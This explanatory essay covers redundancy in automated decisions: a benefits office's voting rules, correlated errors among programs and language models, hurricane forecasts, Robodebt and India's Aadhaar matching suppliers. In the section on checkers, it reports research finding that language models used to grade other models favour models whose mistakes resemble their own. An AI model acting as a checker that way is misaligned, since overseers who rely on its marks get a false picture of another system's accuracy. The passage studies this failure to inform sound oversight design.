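Instead of using a majority vote, the office could refuse a claim if any of its three systems flags it as ineligible, or only if all three do. Suppose 70,000 claimants are eligible and 30,000 are not, and each system is wrong on 5% of each group.

| When the office refuses a claim | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid |
|---|---|---|
| One system flags it, with no others running | 3,500 | 1,500 |
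| Any of three systems flags it | about 9,980 | about 4 |
| At least two of three flag it | about 510 | about 220 |
| All three flag it | about 9 | about 4,280 |

The best rule depends on how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong payment. With these numbers, the majority vote makes the fewest errors in total. But if the office considers a wrong refusal more than about eight times as bad as a wrong payment, it should refuse only when all three systems flag the claim. Refusing on any single flag makes sense only if a wrong payment is more than 44 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

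The office can also use different rules for paying and refusing claims. It could pay a claim at once if no system flags it, which would settle about 60,000 claims with four errors. It could also have a person decide before it refuses anyone.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in the 1980s. As *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises their work, requiring everyone in an organisation to approve a proposal keeps out bad proposals but also rejects good ones, while requiring only one approval lets good proposals through but also accepts bad ones. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), they borrowed the idea from electrical relays. Switches in a row pass current only if all of them close, while switches side by side pass it if any one closes.

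A space agency can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back a safe one. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) adds both errors to Martin Landau's theory of redundancy in government and applies the result to NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If every unit has to approve a launch, each additional unit makes a disaster less likely and a needless delay more likely. If one unit's approval is enough, each additional unit has the opposite effect. This limits Landau's claim that duplicate units make an organisation more reliable, because a duplicate that prevents one kind of error can cause more of the other. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* extends the study to the Food and Drug Administration, which can approve a harmful drug or delay one that AIDS patients need.

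A rule also has to specify what happens when someone is unsure. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against it. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", according to Vice's *how mistakes were made*. Normally they would have had to show that it was safe. With the burden of proof reversed, doubts that would usually have stopped a launch no longer could.

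The benefits office faces a similar question when one of its three systems breaks down or returns "unsure". If the office still requires two flags and counts the missing answer as "no flag", it refuses a claim only if both remaining systems flag it. The number of ineligible people it pays each month would then rise from about 220 to more than 2,900. The office should decide in advance what a missing answer counts as, or send those claims to a person.

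### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has long combined forecasts from several models. Its forecasters consult models that simulate the atmosphere with the equations of physics, along with "consensus" forecasts that merge these models' results. A simple consensus is an average. A corrected consensus weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its usual bias, such as placing storms too far east. In 2025 the center used AI models in its daily work for the first time.

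Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season with where the storms actually went. These are the average errors in nautical miles:

| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 48 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| European model, the best single physics model at these times | 37.8 | 65.2 | 174.5 |
| Simple consensus | 36.2 | 60.1 | 189.7 |
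| Corrected consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 162.4 |
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 26.4 | 41.4 | 173.1 |
| The center's official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 168.5 |

Two days ahead, the corrected consensus had an error 19% smaller than the best physics model's. The center also measures skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline that ignores the current state of the atmosphere. At two days, the corrected consensus had a skill of about 73% and the European model about 66%. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the best single model had about 5% less skill than the consensus forecasts at most forecast times. But DeepMind's model, itself an average of many runs, had a two-day error 21% smaller than the corrected consensus's. The consensus was more accurate at five days, though that comparison covers only 59 forecasts. The corrected consensus was the most accurate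 forecast of storm strength in the 2026 season up to September 6, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

So a combination usually beats a typical member, but it can lose to a member that is much better than the rest. The simple consensus lost to the European model at five days. An office with one very good system and two mediocre ones could make worse decisions by giving each an equal vote. It would do better to use the weaker ones only to pick out claims for review.

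The center can adjust its weights because it learns the storm's actual position two days after making a two-day forecast. A benefits office has to base its weights on the claims that caseworkers decide again.

Averaging forecasts can also partly cancel their errors, whereas yes-or-no decisions, such as a wrong refusal and a right approval, have no useful average. If one model places a storm 60 miles too far east and another places it 40 miles too far west, their average is only 10 miles off.

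Disagreement between the models is informative. Before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, they predicted widely different tracks, one sign of a difficult forecast, according to slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency. Yet the official forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. Forecasters could see from the spread where to take care, but it did not mean their final forecast would be wrong. Similarly, a caseworker may find it easy to decide a claim on which two systems disagree.

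### Language models on the same documents

Recent tests of language models show smaller gains than the arithmetic for independent errors suggests. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), several models and three people coded the same texts. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Replacing the individual models' answers with the models' majority vote raised agreement with individual people by 0.07 on average, and replacing the individual people's answers with the people's majority vote raised agreement with the models by 0.08. Voting therefore removed some of the noise on either side, but an answer that agrees with people's answers can still be wrong.

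In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had each of 28 language models approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers. Each model judged each item four times, which produced 174,384 votes. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. For many of the maths and programming items, the researchers had planted the error.

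Li and Hai then formed committees of three to nine votes and tested every rule from "any one approves" to "all approve". They used half of the items to choose the best rule for each committee and the other half to test it. Their score, where lower is better, adds the share of good items rejected to the share of bad items accepted, with the second share weighted by how much that mistake matters. Majority voting scored 60.25. Choosing the rule by how much each mistake matters, but assuming the models' errors were independent, lowered the score to 52.50. Accounting for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes lowered it further to 50.77.

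More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from deciding which mistake was worse, which an office can do without new software. Allowing for correlated errors also changed the chosen rule in 41% of cases, but an office would find that step hard to repeat. About half of Li and Hai's maths and programming items were faulty, whereas a random sample of 400 benefit claims contains only about 20 errors by any one system, too few to show reliably which systems fail together.

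The comments on food benefits show roughly how far real systems' errors can be from independent. With the fixed categories, the four models correctly identified support or opposition in 91% to 93% of the sample. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 28% of comments, but they disagreed on 8.7%. Part of the gap may come from mistakes in the researchers' own labels, which would make all four models look wrong at once. The rest would be errors the models shared.

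## Why different systems make the same mistakes

Researchers who have tested real software, from 1980s programs to today's language models, have found that different systems share many more errors than they would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two systems would both be wrong on only 250 of the benefits office's 100,000 monthly claims. An office that plans around that figure will expect too much of a second system.

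### What correlation does to the numbers

If two systems have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With p = 5% and r = 0.5, both systems are wrong on about 2.6% of claims, or 2,625 a month. The second system disagrees with the first on the other 2,375 of the first one's 5,000 errors, so it exposes 47.5% of them, compared with 95% if the errors were independent.

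| Error correlation | Claims both systems get wrong | First system's errors exposed | Disagreements for caseworkers to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 0.3 | 1,675 | 66.5% | 6,650 |
| 0.5 | 2,625 | 47.5% | 4,750 |
| 0.8 | 4,050 | 19% | 1,900 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0% | 0 |

In every row except the last, the first system is still wrong in half of the disagreements, but there are fewer disagreements. A low disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret. The office would see about 1,900 disagreements a month if each system were wrong on 5% of claims and their errors had a correlation of 0.8. It would see about the same number if each were wrong on only 1% of claims and their errors were independent.

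The two systems may also differ in accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for the share of claims both get wrong, p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the systems' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the office replaces its second system with one that has a lower correlation with the first, 0.4 instead of 0.5, but is wrong on 10% of claims. Both systems are then wrong on 3.1% of claims, and the new one exposes only 38% of the first one's errors, so it is a worse check than the system it replaced despite the lower correlation.

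### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two systems can make the same mistakes even if their makers never communicated. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, part of their work for NASA on programs for tasks such as flight control. In their model, each case has a difficulty, which is the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would get that case wrong. If a case has a difficulty of 41%, two programs picked at random have about a 17% chance (0.41 × 0.41) of both failing on it.

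Suppose 90% of the benefits office's claims are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% involve irregular earnings, with an error rate of 41%. The average error rate is still 5%. But two separately built systems are both wrong on about 1.7% of claims (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²). That is 1,690 claims a month, nearly seven times as many as with independent errors, and almost all of them involve irregular earnings.

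The extra overlap equals the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. In this example the variance is 0.0144, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Eckhardt and Lee proved that, on average over pairs of programs, errors are independent only if every case is equally hard. They thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

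A majority vote among three systems also gives more wrong answers with these two groups of claims, about 3,690 a month compared with 725 if errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a designer who assumed independence would think five programs were enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would take 17.

Adding systems can raise the error rate if most of them get the hard cases wrong. Suppose 5% of claims are hard, and each system has a 60% chance of error on those and about a 2% chance on the rest. A vote among three systems is wrong on 3.4% of claims, and a vote among nine on 3.7%. With still more systems, the figure rises towards 5%, because the majority becomes almost always wrong on the hard claims.

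### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Eckhardt and Lee used hypothetical difficulty figures because nobody had measured real ones. Knight and Leveson (1986) provided evidence from real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

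The programs were very good individually, with six never failing and the worst getting 99% of the tests right. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if their errors had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. A shared education doesn't seem to explain this, because every fault that programs shared in the early analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

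The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had championed this kind of programming, and three of his former students. They called the experiment a small class project with casual methods and inadequate testing. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

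Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs go wrong on the same input, which is when voting fails. The critics had never tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs and also found that failures were not independent.

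Knight and Leveson made the stronger case on independence, but they never said that duplication is useless, and their results don't show that it is. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer, a large gain, though independence would have made them over 600 times rarer.

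Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with it again because language models make programs much cheaper to write. But if one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect independent errors than there was when 27 students wrote them.

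### Using deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same pool, so a case that is hard for one is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods, each with its own hard cases. They showed that using diverse methods makes several programs less likely to fail together.

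In the benefits example, suppose the second system uses another method and handles claims with irregular earnings well, but has a 41% error rate on a different tenth of the claims, those that depend on medical letters. Each system is still wrong on 5% of claims overall. Both are wrong on the same claim about 0.09% of the time, or 90 claims a month, which is fewer than if their errors were independent. If half the claims that are hard for each system are also hard for the other, both are wrong on about 890 claims a month.

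An office could pair a language model that reads the whole file with an ordinary program that calculates entitlement from dated pay records. The program doesn't read letters, so it can't misread them, and it won't make arithmetic errors. Two language models from rival companies differ much less in method. The office still has to check where each system goes wrong, because using different methods doesn't guarantee different mistakes on a particular set of claims.

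### Measurements on language models

These are average error correlations from three papers published in 2026:

| Source | Models | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 | Judging whether statements are true | 0.25 |
| Kohli | 9 | Judging how sentences relate, on three sets of texts | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Chen | 15 | A hard exam in many subjects | 0.38 |
| Chen | 15 | A mix of easier exams and maths | 0.46 |
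| Chen | 67 | Competition maths | 0.53 |

At an error rate of 5%, correlations in this range mean a second system exposes 45% to 71% of the first one's errors. Benefit claims may differ from all these tasks, so the range is only a starting point. Mistakes in a test's answer key can also inflate the correlation, since every model that gives the right answer is then marked wrong. These mistakes probably don't explain all of the correlation, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 on carefully prepared statements with almost no such mistakes.

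*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth as k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. People disagree about many of the items, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer, so errors should be less common on claims with a clear legal answer.

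Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could be as low as 3%. Even so, an office with three or more systems should count directly how often all of them are wrong, because it can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs.

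*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. This rate is not the same as r. It would always be 100% for a decision to pay or refuse, which has only one wrong answer, but it matters for fields such as the weekly amount. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

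Comparing amounts therefore catches fewer errors than it would if wrong amounts were random. Suppose both systems get the amount wrong on 2,625 claims. If their wrong answers matched 10% of the time, the comparison would miss about 260 of those errors. At 42%, it would miss about 1,100.

Better models don't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Today's models are much stronger than those in these two papers, but Chen's figures, which include leading models of mid-2026, give no sign that the problem has gone away. An office that buys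 the two most accurate systems on the market may get two with unusually similar errors. This can still be the best choice, because there will also be fewer errors to find.

A test on legal questions suggests that an office should have people read disagreements instead of relying on a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted those that were right. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A careful person who read every question on which the models disagreed could therefore have caught most of the errors, though 15 models would have produced many disagreements to read.

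### Checkers that prefer similar models

Correlated errors also make one system less reliable as a check on another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each of the nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own.

One of the nine, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

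Part of this preference could be legitimate, because accurate models resemble each other in giving correct answers. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the model doing the marking. They did not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, but the likely explanation is that a checker will not detect an error that it would make itself.

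The benefits office should therefore test the checker on answers the office knows are wrong, including mistakes typical of the system it checks, even if the checker comes from another company.

### Shared data and shared models

Different systems can make the same mistake because they learned from the same material. If the savings limit changed in January but thousands of web pages still give the old figure, models from several companies may all use that figure. The office can deal with this by giving each system the current rules.

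A wrong record is harder to overcome. When an employer reports someone's wages under the wrong name, every system that reads the report will attribute those wages to the wrong person. Adding more systems won't help, but checking another source, such as payslips or the employer, might.

Two products may also run on the same model. The blogger prue warns that contractors such as Palantir, which build foundation models (large general-purpose models) into their products, could spread the same weaknesses across many agencies. Suppose the benefits office buys a claims system from one company and a checking system from another, and both send the file to the same model. The correlation between their errors may then be close to 1, though perhaps not exactly 1 because the companies give the model different instructions.

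A buyer can't always tell from public information whether two systems use related models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The match doesn't prove that one model was built from the other, but a buyer who saw it should ask the suppliers about it. Contracts should require each supplier to name the underlying model and any later replacement, because suppliers that start with different models can end up using the same one.

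Buying systems from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly. On Chen's mix of exams and maths, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. At a 5% error rate, this difference would raise the share of errors exposed from 45% to 51%. On the hard exam, the correlations differed by only 0.02.

Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they used simple classifiers to read models' internal activity instead of the models' written answers. But the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. About half of this overlap came from the error rates, which switching developers doesn't lower.

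Choosing models for their measured differences seems to help a little more reliably than choosing by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models picked for diversity with groups of similar ability. When each group voted, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though on several tests the difference was less than one question in 100. On the hardest test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but left 5.5 more unanswered. That would be better for a benefits office, since a caseworker can decide the unanswered claims.

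### Robodebt and the shared wrong rule

Systems with different data and different underlying models will still make the same mistake if the office gives them all the same wrong rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a wrong rule on a large scale, though it involved only a single system.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used the Robodebt scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the agency relied on yearly income from tax records. It spread that income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the agency could demand money back.

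Michigan had averaged quarterly wages in the same way. Under the Australian version, someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lived on benefits from January to June, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the tax year.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government accepted in the Federal Court that her debt, which relied on averaging, was not valid. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million for some 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

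Running several systems in parallel would not have revealed the problem. Three systems from three developers, each instructed to average the year's income, would all have calculated A$1,000 a fortnight. Systems that followed the instructions more reliably would have agreed more often.

A second system could have helped only if it had worked from the legislation and fortnightly pay records instead of the agency's instructions. It would then have disagreed with the first on a large share of people with irregular work. An office that sees such a pattern should send the rule to a lawyer before its caseworkers decide thousands of files. Outside reviewers who decide a random sample of cases according to the law can find the same fault without a second system. Appeals can too, if the agency acts on them. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against such debts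 in 2017, but the agency neither challenged his rulings nor ended the scheme.

### Measuring correlation before buying

An office that already monitors its system has most of what it needs to test a possible second one. If staff re-decide 400 random claims each month and find the system wrong on 5%, the office will have about 100 confirmed errors after five months. It can run those 100 claims through each system it is considering. A system that gets 45 of them right would expose about 45% of the current system's errors, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Using only the 20 errors from one month would give a margin of about 22 points, too wide to choose between most products.

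These errors have to come from the random sample. Errors that claimants uncovered by appealing may be unusually obvious, so a second system would probably do better on them than it would in practice.

To calculate r, the office also has to run the other 1,900 claims. Suppose the current system is wrong on 100 of the 2,000, the new one on 120, and both on 55. Then

r = (0.0275 − 0.05 × 0.06) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.06 × 0.94)

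which is about 0.47. The systems disagree on 110 of the 2,000 claims, so caseworkers would have about 5,500 extra files a month. With several products on trial, the office should also count the claims on which all of them are wrong. If the current system and two new ones are all wrong on 40 of the 100 known errors, no vote or comparison among the three can correct more than the other 60.

Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort these results. When a reviewer is wrong and both systems are right, the office wrongly records a shared error. If reviewers are wrong on 4% of claims, two systems with independent errors and a 5% error rate will appear to have a correlation of about 0.4. A senior caseworker should therefore recheck every claim on which both systems differ from the reviewer, which in this example would be about 77 of the 2,000.

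Some useful tests don't require knowing the right answers. For example, the office can run both systems on a few thousand old claims and count the disagreements. The second system can expose an error only when it disagrees with the first, so if the two disagree on only 1% of claims, the second can expose at most 1,000 of the first one's 5,000 monthly errors. A supplier could run this test in a day, and the result may be enough to rule out a product.

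Gorbett and colleagues describe another test, in which each system judges a statement and, separately, its opposite. The office could ask whether a claimant is eligible and then, in a new session, whether the same claimant is ineligible. A system that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both systems do this on the same claim, they must share an error. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses any mistake that a system makes consistently. For example, two systems that averaged income as Robodebt did would pass it.

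These results apply only to the versions the office tested. It should keep the 100 known errors away from suppliers and run them again whenever either supplier changes its model.

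## Three matching systems in India's identity register

India's identity register, Aadhaar, has used both safeguards since its early years. Systems from three suppliers search the register to check whether applicants have already enrolled, and the government uses disagreements among them to measure the systems' errors. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the register, issued the first identity number in September 2010 and had issued about 1.29 billion by March 2021.

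### One number for each person

Every resident should have exactly one 12-digit number, which government programs, banks and phone companies use to check identity. Someone with two numbers could draw the same benefit twice. Names and addresses are easy to falsify, so enrolment staff capture all ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph. Software then compares the fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already in the register.

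This search can produce two kinds of error. In a false match (a false positive), the software mistakes a new applicant for someone already enrolled, and the applicant may be refused a number. In a miss (a false negative), it fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before, and that person gets a second number. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the software scores how similar two scans are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

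The size of the register makes the task harder. With 750 million people enrolled and a million new applicants a day, the software may have to make 9 quadrillion comparisons daily. False matches also increase roughly in proportion to the number of people in the register, according to UIDAI's reply to a critic, reprinted in *Aadhaar and Biometrics* (2016). UIDAI can keep the false match rate steady by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more true matches.

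### Three suppliers behind one interface

Nobody had run such searches on this scale before, so UIDAI hired three suppliers. The Hindu's *Spawning identities in packets* (2012) names them as L1, Accenture and Morpho. Sharma, UIDAI's first director general, explains the reasoning in *UIDAI's Public Policy Innovations* (2016). With a single supplier, the whole program could have stopped if the software failed to cope with a billion records, and the supplier could have dictated its price. UIDAI accepted the cheapest bid and offered the other two places to the next bidders at the same price. In early 2012 officials put the cost at 2.75 rupees per search, compared with a worldwide price of about 20 rupees two years earlier.

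Suppliers store fingerprint data in their own formats, which usually makes it hard to replace a supplier. UIDAI therefore wrote a common interface and required all three to use it. According to UIDAI's *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014), its software sends a supplier's system a reference number and an instruction either to add a person to the supplier's copy of the register or to search for that person. The supplier's system fetches the fingerprint and iris data and returns an answer in a standard form. Because each supplier has a full copy of the register, UIDAI can send any search to any of them and can drop one without stopping enrolment.

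When one system reports a match, UIDAI's software sends the same application to the others. If more than one system reports the match with high confidence, the software rejects the application automatically. Otherwise a person decides. That decision is probably easier than one about a disputed benefit claim, because whether two records belong to the same person is a question of fact and the reviewer can compare the photographs.

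### Which searches go to all three

Sources disagree on whether all three systems search for every applicant. The Hindu reported in January 2012, after a briefing by officials, that UIDAI sent each application through all three at once. But Deccan Herald reported that, when UIDAI awarded the first contracts, its spokesperson said it would divide the searches among the suppliers according to performance. Sharma also describes a division of the work, with only a small share of applications going to all three.

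The stronger evidence is that the three systems divide the searches among them, but it doesn't fully settle the question. UIDAI's 2014 document says that the authority allocates searches by performance, but it also describes software that waits for all the systems to respond. Both could be true if every application goes to all three suppliers, because each must add the person to its copy of the register, but normally only one searches for duplicates.

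The two arrangements catch different errors. If only one system searches, the others check every match it reports, so they can catch its false matches. But when it misses a duplicate, it reports no match, usually no other system searches, and the person gets a second number. The other two systems can therefore reveal a miss only in applications that UIDAI sends to more than one system. According to its 2014 document, these include applications with poor-quality fingerprints or irises, where misses are more likely.

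### Giving more work to the better supplier

UIDAI pays suppliers for each search, and a formula based on accuracy, speed and hardware needs determines how many searches each one gets. To measure accuracy, UIDAI sends some applications to all three suppliers without telling them which ones, so they can't take special care over the test cases. A supplier whose accuracy falls below a set minimum gets no more work until it improves its software. Sharma does not give the weights in the formula or name any supplier that UIDAI suspended.

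The benefits office could do something similar. Suppose it has three suppliers with error rates of 4%, 5% and 6%. If each decides a third of the 100,000 monthly claims, the office makes 5,000 errors a month. If it gives 60% of the claims to the best supplier, 25% to the second and 15% to the third, it makes 4,550. Giving every claim to the best supplier would reduce this to 4,000, but the other two would have little reason to stay, and without them the office would have no other results to compare with the best supplier's.

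The office could secretly send 5,000 of the claims to all three suppliers to find out which is best. If their errors were independent, caseworkers would have to resolve about 710 disagreements. The office would then know each supplier's error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, not counting errors that all three share.

This method depends on the caseworkers' decisions. If the office assumed that a supplier was wrong whenever it disagreed with the other two, it would penalise that supplier for being right when the others had made the same mistake. Suppliers could then win more work by imitating each other, which would make comparing their answers less useful.

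### Counting errors from disagreements

*Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, a set of slides by Nadhamuni, UIDAI's head of technology, describes two ways to measure errors. In the "absolute" method, the testers know the right answers in advance. In the "relative" method, several systems search for the same people, and a person reviews the cases on which they disagree.

Suppose the first system reports that an applicant is already enrolled, but the other two find no match. A reviewer compares the applicant's record with the one the first system found. If the records belong to different people, the first system has made a false match. If they belong to the same person, the other two have each missed a duplicate.

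When the register held 84 million people, this method gave the following results:

| Error | Cases tested | Errors found | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 4 million | 2,309 | 0.057% |
| Miss | 32,000 | 11 | 0.035% |

The second test is much smaller because a system can miss a duplicate only if the person has enrolled before. With only 11 misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.06%, allowing for chance alone.

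UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, published in January 2012, used these rates to predict how the full register would perform. At a million enrolments a day, a false match rate of 0.057% would give reviewers about 570 cases daily. About 0.5% of applications came from people who had already enrolled, which would mean 6 million in a country of 1.2 billion people. If the systems missed 0.035% of those applications, about 2,100 people would get a second number.

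Both predictions assumed that the rates would stay the same as the register grew. But a register of 1.2 billion people is about 14 times as large as the one in the test, which held 84 million. Keeping the same threshold would increase the daily cases from 570 to about 8,000, while raising it would make the systems miss more duplicates. The test therefore can't replace regular measurement as the register grows.

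According to its 2014 document, UIDAI uses each duplicate that one system finds to keep testing the other two. If 0.5% of a million daily applications are duplicates, this provides about 35,000 test cases a week, more than in the original test of misses.

### Duplicates that all three systems miss

The relative method counts a duplicate that all three systems miss as a correct search, because their answers agree. Suppose there were 1,000 duplicates that all three systems missed, in addition to the 32,000 known ones. The true miss rate would be about 3%, but the relative method would still give 0.035%, because it covers only duplicates that at least one system found.

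The systems are likely to miss some of the same repeat enrolments because they all work from the same scans. Someone with worn fingerprints is hard for any of them to recognise. Nadhamuni's slides also mention enrolment operators who scanned their own fingers in place of residents' to help them through the process. If such a resident later enrols again with their own fingers, the new scans won't match the old ones, whichever supplier's software compares them.

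Two systems can also make the same false match. Under the rule in the 2014 document, if both were confident in that match, the software would reject a genuine applicant without human review. The national auditor later described people checking reported duplicates before rejection, so the authority may have changed this rule.

To look for shared misses, UIDAI needed duplicates that it had found without the matching systems. It used 21,000 that it had verified from demographic data, such as names and addresses. It searched for these people in a register of 130 million and counted how many the systems failed to find. Because this test used the absolute method, it could reveal duplicates that every system missed.

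The slide with the result gives a miss rate of 0.0004%, which can't be right for 21,000 cases, since a single miss would be about 0.005%. If the percent sign is a mistake and the figure is a proportion, the miss rate would be 0.04%, or about eight misses. This would fit Nadhamuni's conclusion that the two methods gave comparable results, but the slide does not give the number of misses.

The 21,000 cases were also easier than average, because their scans seemed to be of better quality than the general population's. Most people who enrol twice under the same name are probably honest applicants who grew impatient or lost their paperwork. Someone seeking a second identity for fraud would probably give a different name and so would not be among the 21,000.

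### What the national auditor found

*Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2021) reports that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019 ("nearly" 475,000 in a later passage). That was about 145 a day since 2010. The total is a small share of more than a billion numbers, but more than 200 times the 2,100 that the 2012 rates implied.

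The three systems may not have missed all of these. More people may have applied twice than UIDAI expected, and the register included about 115 million children under five, whom UIDAI had enrolled without scanning their fingerprints or irises. UIDAI told the auditors that it had found few duplicates among the children. It blamed poor-quality scans for some of the other duplicates.

The auditors asked when UIDAI had issued the first and second numbers and how long it had taken to cancel the duplicates, but did not get this information. UIDAI said it had an automated "self-cleaning" process to find duplicates already in the register, but did not say how often the process ran or how many duplicates it had found. At the Bengaluru regional office alone, residents reported 5,388 cases of multiple numbers over five years. The auditors took the 860 reports from 2018–19 as a sign that the automated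 process was not effective enough.

Human reviewers also had more work than the early rates suggested. By March 2019 UIDAI had issued about 8.9 million numbers after manual checks for duplicates, or 0.8% of all numbers issued to people with fingerprints or irises on file. A false match rate of 0.057% would have produced only about 640,000 such cases. The growth of the register may explain part of the difference, and reviewers may have handled faulty scans as well as false matches.

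The audit found that UIDAI enforced penalties weakly, most clearly in authentication, a later step in which software checks whether a person's fingerprint matches the number they give. Suppliers repeatedly missed their accuracy targets for this step. UIDAI's technical centre recommended penalties of about 133 million rupees for the period up to January 2019, but UIDAI never imposed them.

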